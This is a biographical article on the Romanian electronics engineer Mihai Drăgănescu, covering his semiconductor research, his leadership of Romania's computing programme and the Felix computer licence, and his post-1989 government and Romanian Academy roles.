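# Mihai Drăgănescu (1929–2010): Romanian electronics engineer, science official and president of the Romanian Academy

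## How did Drăgănescu become an electronics engineer, and what did he contribute to the field?

Mihai Corneliu Drăgănescu was a Romanian electronics engineer whose career began with vacuum tubes and ended with electronic books on the internet. He was born on 6 October 1929 in Făget, in Prahova county. He taught for some four decades at the Polytechnic Institute of Bucharest (the Polytechnic, today the Politehnica university), directed much of Romania's early computing programme, joined the government after the revolution of December 1989 and then presided over the Romanian Academy. He died in Bucharest in May 2010, on the 29th according to the Academy's biographical entry, *Drăgănescu, Mihai Corneliu*, or on the 30th according to *Academician Drăgănescu, Mihai Corneliu*, a short biography from the separate Academy of Romanian Scientists (AOSR). The year 2008, which sometimes appears, is wrong,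 because the engineers' association AGIR printed the Academy's death notice, *A incetat din viata acad. Mihai Draganescu*, in the first half of June 2010.

Drăgănescu became a corresponding member of the Romanian Academy, the national academy of sciences and letters, on 1 March 1974 and a full member on 22 January 1990. Corresponding membership is the junior grade, and the Academy's members elect people to both. In 1974 he also became a "doctor docent", a degree that ranked above the ordinary doctorate and rewarded a body of research, roughly as the habilitation does in German universities.

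The fullest accounts of his work come from people close to him. Bulucea wrote *Activitatea şi opera academicianului Mihai Drăgănescu în contextul dezvoltării ştiintei şi tehnicii* as a former student whom Drăgănescu had recently recommended for honorary membership of the Academy. Tecuci (2009), in *A Life Dedicated to the Science, Philosophy and Romanian Society*, calls him a "spiritual father". Iancu wrote *Mihai Drăgănescu* after working with him for more than fourteen years. All three knew the man and the institutions at first hand, so they are good sources of detail, but their superlatives need checking.

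### The Polytechnic and Tudor Tănăsescu

Drăgănescu started as an assistant at the Polytechnic in 1951 and earned his degree in electronics there in 1952. He became a lecturer in 1956, a doctor of engineering in 1957, an associate professor in 1958 and a professor in 1965. Between 1962 and 1966 he was vice-dean and then dean of the Faculty of Electronics and Telecommunications, and from 1963 to 1990 he headed its department of electronic devices.

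Tudor Tănăsescu (1901–1959) had founded electronics as a subject in Romania shortly before Drăgănescu began his career. Tănăsescu held the Polytechnic's chair in electronic devices and circuits, wrote on the amplifiers that drive radio transmitters, and ran the electronics section of the Institute of Atomic Physics, according to Academia Română's *Dezvoltarea ştiinţei şi tehnologiei informaţiei şi comunicaţiilor în perioada 1948-1989*. He was also the institute's first technical director, according to *Școala românească de micro- și nanoelectronică* (Dascălu, Pascovici and colleagues, 2018).

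Electronics got its own faculty at the Polytechnic only in 1953, and the Polytechnic's leaders did not take the field very seriously. They admired mechanics and electrical engineering, in which everything followed as theorems from a few basic laws, while electronics depended on measurement, approximation and many laws about particular materials. Bulucea remembers colleagues joking that electronics people closed their currents through the air, because diagrams of tube circuits show a gap between the electrodes, and that their papers were only tacked together.

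Drăgănescu's first research dealt with those tubes. In a vacuum tube, a heated electrode emits electrons, which cross the vacuum to a positive electrode. Any two electrodes also form a capacitor, which stores charge. With nothing between them, their capacitance depends only on their shape and spacing, but the electrons in flight (the space charge) alter it, so it changes with the tube's voltages and currents. His 1957 doctoral thesis was about this dependence, and Tecuci counts it as the first Romanian doctorate on electronic devices. From 1956 to 1958, he also studied how a device with varying capacitance affects an oscillator built around it.

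From 1957 he taught tubes and circuits to the Polytechnic's new class of nuclear engineers. When Tănăsescu left for Dubna, the Soviet nuclear research centre, during the academic year 1958–59, Drăgănescu also took over his course for radio engineers. Tănăsescu had left things unsaid so that students would work them out later, while Drăgănescu explained everything as he went, an approach Tănăsescu approved of. Drăgănescu's examinations included routine calculations, which students had to solve to pass, and a problem that they could not answer with a memorised formula.

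### The monograph of 1962

Drăgănescu brought a new subject, semiconductors, to the Polytechnic. Pure silicon or germanium conducts poorly. Traces of phosphorus make it n-type by adding spare electrons. Traces of boron make it p-type by leaving electron vacancies, called holes, which behave like mobile positive charges. A p-n junction forms where the two types meet. A voltage applied in one direction drives holes into the n side and electrons into the p side, so current flows. The opposite voltage pulls both away from the boundary, and the current almost stops. A single junction therefore works as a diode, a one-way valve for current. A bipolar transistor has two junctions that share a thin middle layer, and a small current into that layer controls a much larger one across it.

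Drăgănescu published *Procese electronice în dispozitive semiconductoare de circuit* ("Electronic processes in semiconductor circuit devices") with the Academy's press in 1962. Half of the book covers conduction in semiconductor materials and junctions, and the other half covers the transistor. In the preface, he wrote that the study of a process ends once it accounts for the device's measured characteristic or its equivalent circuit, the small network of resistors and capacitors that a circuit designer substitutes for the device. He treated the quantum theory of solids as known and left it out. Bulucea thinks this was right, since even a minimal treatment would have taken up a third of the book.

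The approach came from the American physicist William Shockley, whose 1949 paper on p-n junctions turned the physics into formulas engineers could use. Soviet work focused more on academic physics and would have been the safer model in Romania in 1962. Drăgănescu cited both American and Soviet work, but his first reference was to the Soviet physicist Abram Ioffe, and he left out the history of the transistor's invention in America, which might have irritated the authorities. Bulucea sees these choices as tact and credits the book with introducing Romanian engineers to the approach the industry later followed.

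The book won the State Prize, in 1964 according to the Academy's record and in 1965 according to Bulucea's. It became the main reference for Romanian device engineers. Hardly anyone abroad could read the Romanian text, and only some of its results appeared in international journals.

### One result worked through

Drăgănescu's addition to Shockley's work is easiest to see in the diffusion capacitance. Holes that cross a junction into the n side diffuse away from it, and each lasts an average time τ before it meets an electron and disappears. If holes carry nearly all of a steady current I, the current therefore maintains a charge Q = Iτ in the n side. A small increase in voltage increases this charge, so the diode behaves in a circuit as if it had a capacitor inside it.

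The quick way to find this capacitance is to assume that the stored charge Q follows the voltage without delay, which is called the quasi-static assumption. The capacitance is then the rate of change of Q with voltage, which equals Gτ, where G is the diode's small-signal conductance. G equals the current divided by the thermal voltage (25.9 mV at room temperature).

The full equations give something else. For a long diode, one in which the holes die out well before they reach the far contact, the response to a small alternating voltage of angular frequency ω is the admittance

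Y = G√(1 + jωτ),

where j is the square root of −1 and the part multiplied by j describes the storage of charge. When ωτ is small, the root is close to 1 + jωτ/2, so that

Y ≈ G + jω(Gτ/2).

The capacitance is Gτ/2, half the quasi-static value. For a current of 1 mA and a lifetime of 1 µs, G is 0.0386 siemens, so the quasi-static value is about 39 nF and the true low-frequency value is about 19 nF.

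Shockley had the correct factor in 1949, but he remarked only in passing that the difference came from the nature of the semiconductor equations. Drăgănescu gave the physical reason and supported it mathematically. Charge takes time to build up in the n region because it arrives by diffusion. The current entering the region both adds to the stored holes and replaces those that disappear. The stored charge lags slightly behind the voltage, so the replacement current lags too, and its lagging part cancels exactly half of the charging current.

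So Drăgănescu supplied the explanation for Shockley's number. Bulucea extended the analysis in 1968 with a distributed circuit model that he solved on a computer. He also complains that most later textbooks, including respectable recent ones, still use the quasi-static method.

### Other research, and the claim of priority

Drăgănescu studied transistors at high-level injection from 1960 to 1962. The simple theory of the junction assumes that the injected carriers are few compared with those already present. This assumption fails at large currents, and the equations can then no longer be simplified enough to solve by hand. He combined Soviet and American treatments with contributions of his own, which Tecuci calls the Matz–Drăgănescu theory, and correctly concluded that a rigorous solution would need electronic computers. Engineers got such solutions routinely only after 1980, once commercial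 simulation programs had spread.

Between 1961 and 1965 he studied inductive effects, in which a semiconductor device responds like a coil and its current lags behind the voltage. A typical cause is a delayed drop in resistance as a rising current gradually fills the material with carriers. In 1964 and 1965 he simplified the theory of the dielectric diode, a solid-state counterpart of the vacuum tube. In this device, one contact injects carriers into an insulator, and the charge of those carriers limits the current. This work returned to space charge, which he had studied in his thesis.

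These original results are specialised, and most of the monograph was synthesis. Drăgănescu claimed originality only for how he had organised the material, which Bulucea considers too modest. But selecting the material took real work, because the journals were full of papers that would not last and manufacturing methods changed so fast that a survey could be out of date before it was printed.

His admirers make larger claims for the book. Academia Română places it among the first volumes in the field anywhere in the world, and AOSR, which gets the title wrong, calls it a world priority. Bulucea's own list of comparable books is enough to test both:

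| Author | Year |
|---|---|
| Shockley | 1950 |
| Spenke | 1955 |
| van der Ziel | 1957 |
| Ioffe | 1957 |
| Phillips | 1962 |
| **Drăgănescu** | **1962** |
| Moll | 1964 |
| Pritchard | 1967 |

Four authors came before him and one published in the same year. The true number of predecessors was higher, because Bulucea left the rest of the Soviet output out of his count as too uneven in quality. The claim of "world priority" is therefore false, but "among the first" is fair if it means an early book, published two years before Moll's well-known text. That is impressive enough for a country that was still learning to make transistors.

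Most of Drăgănescu's foreign recognition came from the IEEE, the international Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, based in New York. He joined in 1965, became a senior member in 1976 and chaired its Romanian section, which was still being formed, from 1986 to 1990. The IEEE made him a Fellow in 1994 and a Life Fellow in 1997, and gave him its Millennium medal in 2000. The 1994 fellowship is the most significant of these honours, since the "Life" prefix depends on age and years of membership.

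### The doctoral school

In *Electronica românească*, Drăgulinescu, Millea and Drăgulănescu credit Tănăsescu with the Romanian school of electronics, and Drăgănescu and his student Dan Dascălu with the school of microelectronics that followed. Bulucea describes how the department worked in the 1960s. In 1964, days before the programme closed for the Polytechnic's scientific session, the rector's office noted that the department had submitted nothing. Drăgănescu summoned his assistants, sketched a paper on a general formulation of the equations of semiconductor devices, and assigned everyone, including himself, a chapter. Nobody went home until the text was ready for the typist. When Drăgănescu couldn't write fast enough to keep up with his thoughts, he used shorthand.

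Drăgănescu also looked after his staff. In 1965 the Polytechnic declared Bulucea unfit to educate communist students, after a protest about young assistants' housing. Drăgănescu promised to help, and Bulucea was only transferred to IPRS-Băneasa, the semiconductor factory in Bucharest. Bulucea's praise of him may partly reflect gratitude for this. But Bulucea also reports hearing from colleagues that the department's good atmosphere declined once Drăgănescu took on national duties and began to delegate the running of it.

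The doctoral programme had to teach the quantum mechanics and solid-state physics on which semiconductor devices depend, because the Polytechnic's engineers had learned little of either. The first candidates sat in on courses at the University of Bucharest and read Western books, often in Russian translations, which were easy to buy. They took turns presenting chapters to one another, sometimes in Drăgănescu's flat. He wrote further chapters for them, which they criticised in manuscript, and in 1972 he published the collection as *Electronica corpului solid* ("Solid-state electronics"). Later doctoral students had to pass an examination on it. The book, written for teaching, covers conduction in solids from an engineer's point of view and includes much of the physics that he had left out in 1962.

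Dascălu finished first. According to a memorial notice from Academia Română, he defended a thesis on space-charge-limited currents in solids in November 1970, with experimental results from a research stay in Birmingham. He later published two monographs in English, in 1974 and 1977, which reached readers Drăgănescu's book had missed. The Academy's history of information technology lists 26 doctorates under Drăgănescu between 1970 and 1999. Bulucea received his in 1974. Gheorghe Samachişă, who received his in 1977, left for Silicon Valley in the early 1980s, where Academia Română credits him with inventing a type of flash memory and helping to found SanDisk. Eight of the 26 graduates were supervising doctorates in Bucharest when the Academy compiled its list.

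The school was too small to staff an industry. Dascălu and colleagues call it important for training specialists but point out that most of the people who sustained Romanian semiconductor research and production learned on the job. Drăgănescu also contributed to this on-the-job training by founding a research institute for electronic components in 1969.

### Functional electronics

Drăgănescu's last large engineering project was a discipline he called functional electronics. J. A. Morton of Bell Laboratories had used the term in 1959 for devices that would do a job through the physical properties of a material, without a complex network of wired components. The industry instead put ever more transistors on a chip. In the 1970s Drăgănescu redefined the term to mean the study of devices in which circuits and stored information work together on one physical support. He began teaching the subject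 in 1978, and his course included the electronics faculty's first lectures on artificial intelligence. He wrote the book *Electronica funcţională* with his former doctoral students Gheorghe Ștefan and Corneliu Burileanu. It is dated 1991 in most records and 1992 in Tecuci's bibliography.

In *Funcţia electronică = circuit & informaţie*, Ştefan explains the idea by comparing two ways to design a chip that performs a complicated function. An engineer can draw a custom circuit, which must be as complicated as the function, or use a simple, regular, programmable circuit and put the complication into the program. In the second design, stored information does work that wiring would otherwise do. The second chip may be larger, but manufacturers can multiply identical cells far more easily than they can design and check irregular ones.

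By 2003 this was ordinary practice, known as embedded systems, and Ştefan argues that its practitioners were doing functional electronics without knowing it. The comparison supports the view that Drăgănescu had foresight, but it is not evidence that he influenced the practice. Ştefan also has a stake in the matter as co-author of the book.

Bulucea, in *Electronica funcțională la apropierea de limitele miniaturizarii electronice*, admits that the name never caught on, probably because engineers already called a chip "functional" when it passed its electrical test. He also uses the term differently from Ştefan, applying it to experimental devices that might one day replace the silicon transistor, such as memory blocks that cannot be divided into separate components. This is much closer to Morton's meaning than to a programmable chip. Drăgănescu's own course covered both meanings, and in an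 early version he also lectured on possible "agnitronic" devices, named after the Vedic fire god Agni, which would connect people to the deeper reality of his philosophy.

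## What did he do for Romania's computer and chip industry before 1989?

From 1965 Drăgănescu spent more and more of his time on national planning for research and computing. Few people in Romania then saw much connection between semiconductors and computers. Bulucea recalls that the main Romanian product that used transistors was the portable radio.

Romania had computers of its own. The engineer Victor Toma had CIFA-1, a machine with 1,500 vacuum tubes, running at the Institute of Atomic Physics in 1957, and groups in Timişoara and Cluj built others over the next decade. Iancu (2011) writes in *Trepte în dezvoltarea ştiinţei şi tehnologiei informaţiei și comunicaţiilor în România* that Toma's laboratory ran around the clock at busy times and taught its users to write their own programs. But research groups built these machines one or two at a time, mostly for scientific and technical calculations,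 and few reached industry.

### The programme of June 1967

In 1967 Romania had 1.6 computers per million inhabitants, or about thirty machines for some 19 million people. According to Filip's *Professor Mihai Drăgănescu and The Birth of The Romanian I&CT Sector*, Greece had 10 per million that year, Italy 22, Austria 24, France and Belgium 32, Denmark 37 and West Germany 46.

In 1966, Drăgănescu and the mathematician Nicolae Teodorescu sent the country's leaders a memorandum proposing that Romania bring computers into its economy and society. The Romanian Academy also counts the mathematicians Grigore Moisil and Tiberiu Popoviciu and the economist Manea Mănescu, who later became prime minister, among the initiators of the idea. It therefore had political backing early on.

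He led the team of five that turned it into a programme in 1967. The others were Mircea Petrescu, who also taught at the Polytechnic; Victor Iancovici and Nicolae Sucitulescu, from the State Planning Committee; and Nicolae Costake, from the state statistics office. Larger groups, with members from the ministries, the National Bank and the universities, drafted separate reports on using computers, manufacturing them and training staff. More than a hundred specialists and officials debated the draft from 15 to 17 May. The government adopted the programme on 22 June according to Iancu, or 21 June according to Filip.

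The programme had three lines of action: equipping the economy with computers, building a Romanian network for research, production and maintenance, and preparing the people to run it all. For 1970 the authors estimated that Romania would need at least:

| Staff | Number |
|---|---|
| Analysts | 100 |
| Programmers | 450 |
| Electronics engineers for maintenance and construction | 100 |
| Electronics technicians | 300 |
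| Operators | 400 |

That makes 1,350 people, only a third of whom would write programs. Almost as many would build or maintain the machines. The plan was to train some of them at foreign suppliers' centres and send the best to foreign universities. It also included new university courses in Bucharest, Iaşi and Cluj, one of them in economic cybernetics, which applied computing and control theory to economic management.

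### The Government Computing Commission

On 1 November 1967 the government set up a commission to carry out the programme, under the first deputy prime minister, Ilie Verdeţ. Its full title was the Government Commission for Equipping the National Economy with Modern Computing Equipment and Automating Data Processing. Drăgănescu became its permanent secretary and ran its secretariat for nearly four years.

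The secretariat prepared decisions for others to make. Bulucea says the country's political leaders decided on investment in computing, and he credits them with choosing an engineer who could check the details himself. Each new factory needed thousands of pages of studies, cost calculations and justifications, and fewer people were available to write and review them at higher levels. Much of Drăgănescu's work from these years therefore appears unsigned in official volumes, some of them secret. Bulucea expects people to keep arguing about who did what, and thinks no single person can take credit for creating Romanian computing.

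The programme had opponents from the start. According to Iancu, they formed around the economic section of the Communist Party's Central Committee and included economists and a few engineers who processed state statistics on outdated electromechanical equipment. The programme's supporters, backed by the Council of Ministers, were engineers, researchers and most of the teachers at the technical universities. They wanted modern computers quickly, regardless of the plans of Comecon, the Soviet-led economic bloc, and they won.

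This account comes from the winning side. Iancu says the statisticians argued without conviction and that duplicitous people urged them on, but he doesn't set out their case. Drăgănescu's own team also included Costake, who worked for the statistics office, and Petrescu, who worked for both the Central Committee's science section and the Polytechnic. The quarrel therefore looks more like one within the party and the ministries than one between party men and engineers.

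### The Moscow talks

The Soviet Union wanted the Comecon countries to build one family of computers together. Szabo (2015) writes in *Hungary's Early Years in the Ryad* that the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin initiated this Unified System, or Ryad, in 1968, though Iancu dates the first Soviet proposal to 1967. The machines were to be copies of the American IBM 360 series, with different countries responsible for different models. A program written for a small model was supposed to run on a larger one (upward compatibility). Copying IBM made sense because the 360 family had, according to Iancu, about 60% of the world market for medium and large computers.

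Romania's objection was as much political as technical. The Soviet Union was the main buyer in Comecon and, according to Iancu, set each country's yearly production by political criteria. Romania had refused to join the invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, so it could expect to do badly. Its leaders decided not to join the computing commission until the country was producing a modern computer of its own.

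Drăgănescu took a government delegation to Moscow on 21 September 1968, a month after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, to discuss setting up the joint commission. According to Iancu, the Soviet side opened by saying there was nothing to discuss. It claimed that the socialist countries had limited sovereignty, that the Soviet Union had already created the commission on their behalf, and that this was its first meeting. When the Romanians objected, the Soviet side agreed to negotiate.

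Iancu cites no minutes for this scene and may well have heard about it from Drăgănescu himself, but the language about sovereignty matches the doctrine Moscow was using to defend the invasion that autumn. Drăgănescu only kept the question open. It was the leadership in Bucharest that set the policy of staying out until Romania had its own machine.

Romania joined later, after the first trial batch of its new computer, and got better terms than it could have had in 1968. It sold peripheral equipment to its partners for convertible roubles, an arrangement that Iancu says other countries did not get.

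### The French licence

Third-generation computers used integrated circuits, which put many components on one piece of silicon, and Romania could make neither the circuits nor the computers. The Western embargo on high technology ruled out buying licences, which even Iancu thinks would have been better. France was the exception because it had a similar grievance. The United States had refused to sell it a powerful computer, and de Gaulle's government launched a national computing programme in 1966. *Plan Calcul* (2022) traces this history through the programme's archives.

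De Gaulle visited Romania in May 1968, four months before the Moscow talks, and supposedly told his officials to give the Romanians everything they wanted. Iancu got this story from Vasile Baltac, a computer engineer from Timişoara. If the order of events is right, Romania was already close to choosing France before the confrontation in Moscow, which only strengthened that choice.

According to the Romanian Academy's *Academician Mihai Drăgănescu*, Drăgănescu led the negotiations for a computer factory and an integrated-circuit factory, and talked to several advanced countries before the deal with France. He signed the cooperation agreement, which was secret at the time. France later admitted him to the Legion of Honour. Filip dates the award to 1991, when Drăgănescu was president of the Academy. It is also dated to 1971, which would make the award look much more like a reward for the licence.

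The computer was the IRIS 50, made by the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique, the French firm at the centre of the national programme. Its Romanian version was the Felix C-256. According to Wikipedia's *Felix C*, the number is the size of the main memory in kilobytes, as it is in the names of the smaller C-32 and the larger C-512 and C-1024. Production of the C-256 began in 1970, according to Today Software Magazine. The first machines came from a Bucharest plant that made automation equipment, Nicolae Ţăpuş recounts in the volume edited by Filip (2018), *Ştiinţa şi tehnologia informaţiei în România*.

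### Was it the right machine?

The IRIS 50 was so new that French and Romanian engineers were learning to manufacture it at the same time. Few customers anywhere had one, so few programs existed for it. Software for other computers would not run with the Felix's operating system, SIRIS-3, or with its file and database management systems. Romanian programmers therefore had to write applications for each field themselves.

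Critics also disliked having to use the Felix by batch processing. A user prepared a job elsewhere, brought it to a computing centre and waited for a turn. Anyone who found a mistake in the results had to correct the job and queue again. This worked well enough at first, but as demand grew, problems with distance, scheduling and organisation got worse and the complaints became fierce. Iancu calls many of the attacks malicious and says that some came from people who knew perfectly well about the embargo.

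He defends the licence by arguing that Romanian specialists could not have designed a comparable system in a short time, that the licence trained large numbers of people to an international standard, and that it allowed the country to approach computing as a whole. He adds that Romania was the first Comecon member to produce a third-generation computer and that it exported computing equipment to the other members until 1989.

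The argument about speed is convincing, because Toma's group and the others had built good computers but never a series with an operating system, peripherals and a service network. Training is harder to credit to this machine, since people could have trained on any modern computer. The comparison with a purely Romanian design leaves out a harder one, with the IBM-compatible family that Romania had turned down in Moscow. Romanian programmers could have used that family to share work with the rest of the bloc and draw on the largest stock of software in the world.

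Iancu would answer that joining in 1968 meant accepting Soviet planning and waiting for partners. That was a real risk, though perhaps a smaller one than he suggests. Szabo notes that Hungary took on the smallest model in the series, the R10, which had no counterpart in IBM's range, so membership left some room for national solutions.

Engineers partly eased the drawbacks. In 1970 the Polytechnic's computing centre developed a system that let several users work with a computer interactively. In 1972 the new computing institute showed terminals working over telephone lines, a first for Romania according to Politehnica University Timisoara's *From MECIPT to ITC and back* (2018). These were early demonstrations, and ordinary users still had to queue. The Felix nonetheless remained in productive use for about ten years, mostly in industrial control and administration.

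Baltac is the nearest thing to a witness from outside Drăgănescu's circle. He had worked on Timişoara's transistor computers from 1962 and became the first director of the Institute for Computing Technology (ITC), where he saw the licence from the recipients' side. According to the Timişoara account, published for an anniversary that he attended, professors headed by Drăgănescu did initiate the 1967 programme. But Baltac's institute existed because of that programme, so he too had reasons to think well of it.

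### What the programme built

The licence needed a whole industry around it. The founding dates give some idea of how quickly it grew:

| Year | Institution | Work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Faculty of Economic Calculation and Cybernetics, Bucharest | Training economists in computing | Filip |
| 1967–68 | Computer section at the Polytechnic | Training computer engineers | Filip |
| 1968 | Institute for Computing Technology (ITC) | Designing and adapting computers | Politehnica University Timisoara |
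| 1968 | Maintenance enterprise (IIRUC) | Servicing computers nationwide | Filip |
| 1969 | Institute for electronic components | Semiconductor research | Bulucea |
| 1971 | Central Institute for Informatics (ICI) | Software, training and coordination | Iancu |
| 1975 | Peripheral equipment enterprise (FEPER) | Printers, terminals and tape units | Filip |

A computer factory opened in Bucharest's Pipera district. Another factory, in Timişoara, made ferrite memories, which stored each binary digit in a tiny magnetic ring. It grew out of a workshop that the ITC had proposed, based on a memory module and a manufacturing process from the ITC's own Timişoara branch rather than on the French licence. Rom Control Data, a joint venture using American technology, made peripherals. Filip lists it and FEPER among the programme's results for 1967 to 1970, but Today Software Magazine dates both to 1975,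 well after the Commission had ceased to exist.

The planners also set up regional computing centres outside Bucharest, in Timişoara, Cluj, Iaşi and Pitești, and intended to open one in every county capital. The centres processed data for local organisations and trained future users. Specialised high schools taught informatics. Bulucea remarks that Romania had a network of computing centres before it had the technology to connect them electronically.

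The components institute at Băneasa is the clearest example of something Drăgănescu founded himself. He organised it with the engineer Ioan Bătrâna and was its first director, in 1969 and 1970, before Bătrâna took over. It was meant to give Romania its own expertise in silicon devices as the industry moved on from germanium. Drăgănescu kept advising its managers and established a link with the University of California, Berkeley, where Bulucea and several others went to train.

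Bulucea later helped build Microelectronica, a chip factory that grew out of the same programme and made silicon circuits without a foreign licence. Romania had no specialist builders for such a plant, so the job went to a Bucharest trust that usually built farm buildings. He considers the factory a success and blames its eventual closure on the cost of keeping up, as the price of a plant rose from a few million dollars to more than three billion.

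By 1989 the maintenance enterprise alone employed 9,864 people, seven times the programme's estimate of the staff needed for all of Romanian computing in 1970.

### The promise of 1971

The most ambitious part of the plan was a national informatics system, in which computers in enterprises, ministries and other state bodies would exchange data. Drăgănescu's secretariat had studied the idea in 1969 and concluded that nobody could build such a system all at once. Each enterprise would first need its own computing centre. The parts had to be compatible, managers had to help design the system at every stage, and the country needed lines that could carry data. The system would then grow through correction and experience.

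In 1971 the camp that had lost in 1967 persuaded the leadership that the whole system could be ready within a few years. The government dissolved the Commission the same year. In Iancu's view, this began a period of overlapping institutions, confused lines of command and indifference to specialists' opinions. Bulucea saw nothing wrong with ending the Commission, because he thought it had done its job.

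The system was not ready on time. Engineers wrote useful programs for managing stock, recording taxes and controlling industrial processes, but these were not connected to each other. By the 1980s the failure to deliver the promised system had discredited the idea, and the leadership stopped investing in computing. Romania had largely stopped importing computers in the early 1970s, and in the early 1980s it also cut off imports of Western components, including those its own factories needed.

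Academia Română and Iancu both trace the loss of support to the promise of 1971. Their accounts should count as one source, because the wording is nearly identical and Iancu is scientific secretary of the Academy section that published the other account. The promise also cannot be the only cause, since the regime was cutting imports across the whole economy in the 1980s to repay its foreign debt. Romanian engineers carried on by building minicomputers compatible with the American PDP-11 and small machines compatible with the IBM PC, while many others emigrated.

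### The Central Institute for Informatics

Drăgănescu headed the Central Institute for Informatics during these years. Iancu and Academia Română say he took over in 1976, while Filip says 1974. According to the earlier text from the Romanian Academy, he ran Romanian informatics directly for 13 years. Nearly four years at the Commission and nine at the institute add up to that, which makes 1976 more likely.

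He steered the institute's research towards artificial intelligence, robotics and industrial computing. In 1981 it held Romania's first national symposium on artificial intelligence, and a team under Dan Tufiş completed the country's first system for holding a dialogue in Romanian. The program analysed the word forms in a question, matched the sentence against templates for a particular subject, and worked out a reply using methods from automated theorem proving. Another laboratory at the institute worked on computer control for the steelworks at Reşiţa and Galaţi.

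The authorities dissolved the institute in 1985, the same year the national programme ended, and Drăgănescu went back to his department at the Polytechnic. Bulucea, who was still in Romania, did not understand the decision. He thought that the institute, unlike the Commission, still had work to do, and that a centrally planned state was well suited to supporting it. A national research institute in Bucharest uses the initials ICI today, and Filip treats it as the one Drăgănescu directed.

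## What did he do in government and as president of the Romanian Academy?

When the Ceaușescu regime fell in December 1989, Drăgănescu was sixty and back in his department at the Polytechnic, having lost his computing post in 1985. The uprising began in Timișoara on 16 December and spread to Bucharest on the 21st. Just after noon on the 22nd, crowds forced their way into the Communist Party's Central Committee building. On 25 December a court in Târgoviște condemned Nicolae and Elena Ceaușescu after a hurried trial, and soldiers shot them. The historian Răzvan Theodorescu sets out this chronology in the Academy's journal, Academica (2019). In the same issue, the Academy's president, Ioan-Aurel Pop, puts the number of dead at more than a thousand.

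The Council of the National Salvation Front, led by Ion Iliescu, took power on 22 December 1989. Five days later it defined its powers in *Decret-Lege Nr. 2 din 27 decembrie 1989* (1989). The Council had 145 members and could issue decrees with the force of law by a simple majority. It also appointed the prime minister and approved his cabinet. Petre Roman, who taught hydraulics at the Polytechnic, became prime minister of the provisional government, and Drăgănescu became a deputy prime minister.

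Neither Tecuci nor Bulucea explains the choice. Plausible reasons include that Drăgănescu and Roman worked at the same institution and that few Romanian engineers had run anything as large as the national computing programme.

His duties are also hard to determine. Academia Română's *Membrii secţiei decedaţi*, which contains entries on deceased Academy members, lists the post under 1989 and 1990 but mentions no portfolio. He certainly worked on the law that reorganised the Academy. According to Academia Română's *Secţia de Ştiinţa şi Tehnologia Informaţiei*, he also prompted the creation of a government-level National Informatics Commission in 1990, though he could have done so in either of the offices he held that year.

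He was in the government by 5 January 1990, when the Academy law appeared, and he became president of the Academy on 2 February. The provisional government lasted until the summer. *Romania's Government* (Ion and Gheorghe, 1990) records that Roman presented its successor to parliament on 28 June. If Drăgănescu stayed to the end, he held both posts for nearly five months. His Academy entry mentions no resignation in February, so the posts probably overlapped, but the years alone don't prove it.

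### What had happened to the Academy

The Academy managed its own affairs under a law of 1879 until it lost that right in 1948. Otiman (2023) recounts the loss in detail in *Anul 1948, moment de cumpănă pentru Academia Română*. He is honorary president of the Academy's Timișoara branch and writes about these events with open anger, but he gives dates and counts.

Part of the pressure came from the Academy's own scientific section, which wanted research institutes and state money to run them, and pushed for a new law in May 1948. The historian Nicolae Bănescu objected that this would abolish the old Academy and that state tutelage would end in the enslavement of the mind. Traian Săvulescu, a scientist who had become a deputy head of the government that April, compared the existing Academy to a club of nostalgic retired gentlemen.

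Săvulescu's side won. A June decree made the Academy a state institution under the Council of Ministers and barred anyone who had served "fascism and reaction". The government treated having been a minister or having worked for the old political parties as evidence of such service. In August it appointed 55 of the old members and 11 new ones to what was now the Academy of the Romanian People's Republic.

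That left out 113 people, just over two thirds of the old membership: 26 full members, 58 corresponding members and 29 honorary members. The historical section lost the most full members, 14 of the 26, but the purge also removed scientists, including the engineer Nicolae Vasilescu-Karpen, who had presented the scientific section's case for reform a few months earlier. The regime imprisoned 31 members of the Academy, nine of whom died in prison. In November the government also took most of the Academy's property, leaving it nine of its sixty buildings.

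According to the historian Dan Berindei, quoted by Otiman, the Academy recovered once Stalinism loosened, and its reputation grew in the West, but its hardest period began in the late 1960s. It lost its institutes one after another on Ceaușescu's orders and admitted almost no new members, though Nicolae and Elena Ceaușescu were among those it did admit. By December 1989 it had 93 members, seven employees and no research institute. Drăgănescu was one of its 59 corresponding members.

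### Decree-Law 4

The Academy law, Decree-Law 4 of 5 January 1990, came nine days after the Council defined its own powers. According to an Academy statement printed by AGIR, Drăgănescu worked on the law while he was deputy prime minister, and Tecuci says that he made it a top priority for the new government. The power to issue decree-laws belonged to the Council, so Drăgănescu needed its agreement as well as Roman's, although Tecuci says that the government promulgated the law.

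The main change was that the Academy governed itself again, as it had before 1948. It also began to renew its membership. The general assembly promoted Drăgănescu to full member on 22 January, and he became president on 2 February. He replaced Radu Voinea, a professor of mechanics at the Polytechnic who had been president since 1984.

Within four weeks, Drăgănescu had gone from preparing the Academy's new law to leading the Academy under it. Săvulescu had set an awkward precedent in 1948, when he pressed for a new Academy from a senior government post and then became its president. Drăgănescu used his position for the opposite purpose, to give up state control over the institution he was about to lead. But the Academy lost and regained its independence in much the same way, through a member with a seat in the government.

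Further government decisions placed research institutes under the Academy. Stan (2020), in *POST-REVOLUTION ROMANIA, 1990*, gives the example of the Institute of Geodynamics, which came under the Academy on 3 April 1990. The general status of research institutes was still unsettled in December, when Guvernul României's *Hotărârea 1284* (1990) gave the Academy and the ministries sixty days to propose which institutes should become public institutions by law.

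The decree-law did not return the Academy's property. Otiman thinks a single article would have been enough to return the surviving assets, compensate the Academy for the lost ones, revalue the shares and bonds, and hand back the manuscripts, art and coins. He blames the post-communist state and doesn't mention Drăgănescu. It is not known whether Drăgănescu tried to include such an article. It would have been a lot to ask in the first week of January 1990, since Romania passed its first law returning farmland only in 1991. Without one, the Academy's library had to wait until 2012 to get back more than 30,000 documents that the communist authorities had moved to the State Archives.

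### Restoring members and electing new ones

The Academy restored 97 of the 113 members purged in 1948, by votes of the general assembly on 3 July 1990 and 11 May 1994. Drăgănescu had been out of office for almost four months by the second vote, although admirers credit him with all the restorations. The other 16 may have been left out partly because the communist Academy had already re-elected some of the purged members from 1955 onward.

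The restoration treated these people as if they had never stopped being members and the purge had never had legal force. They included the philosopher Lucian Blaga, the sociologist Dimitrie Gusti and the politician Iuliu Maniu, who had died in prison. Otiman notes that all the excluded members were dead when the Academy restored their rights.

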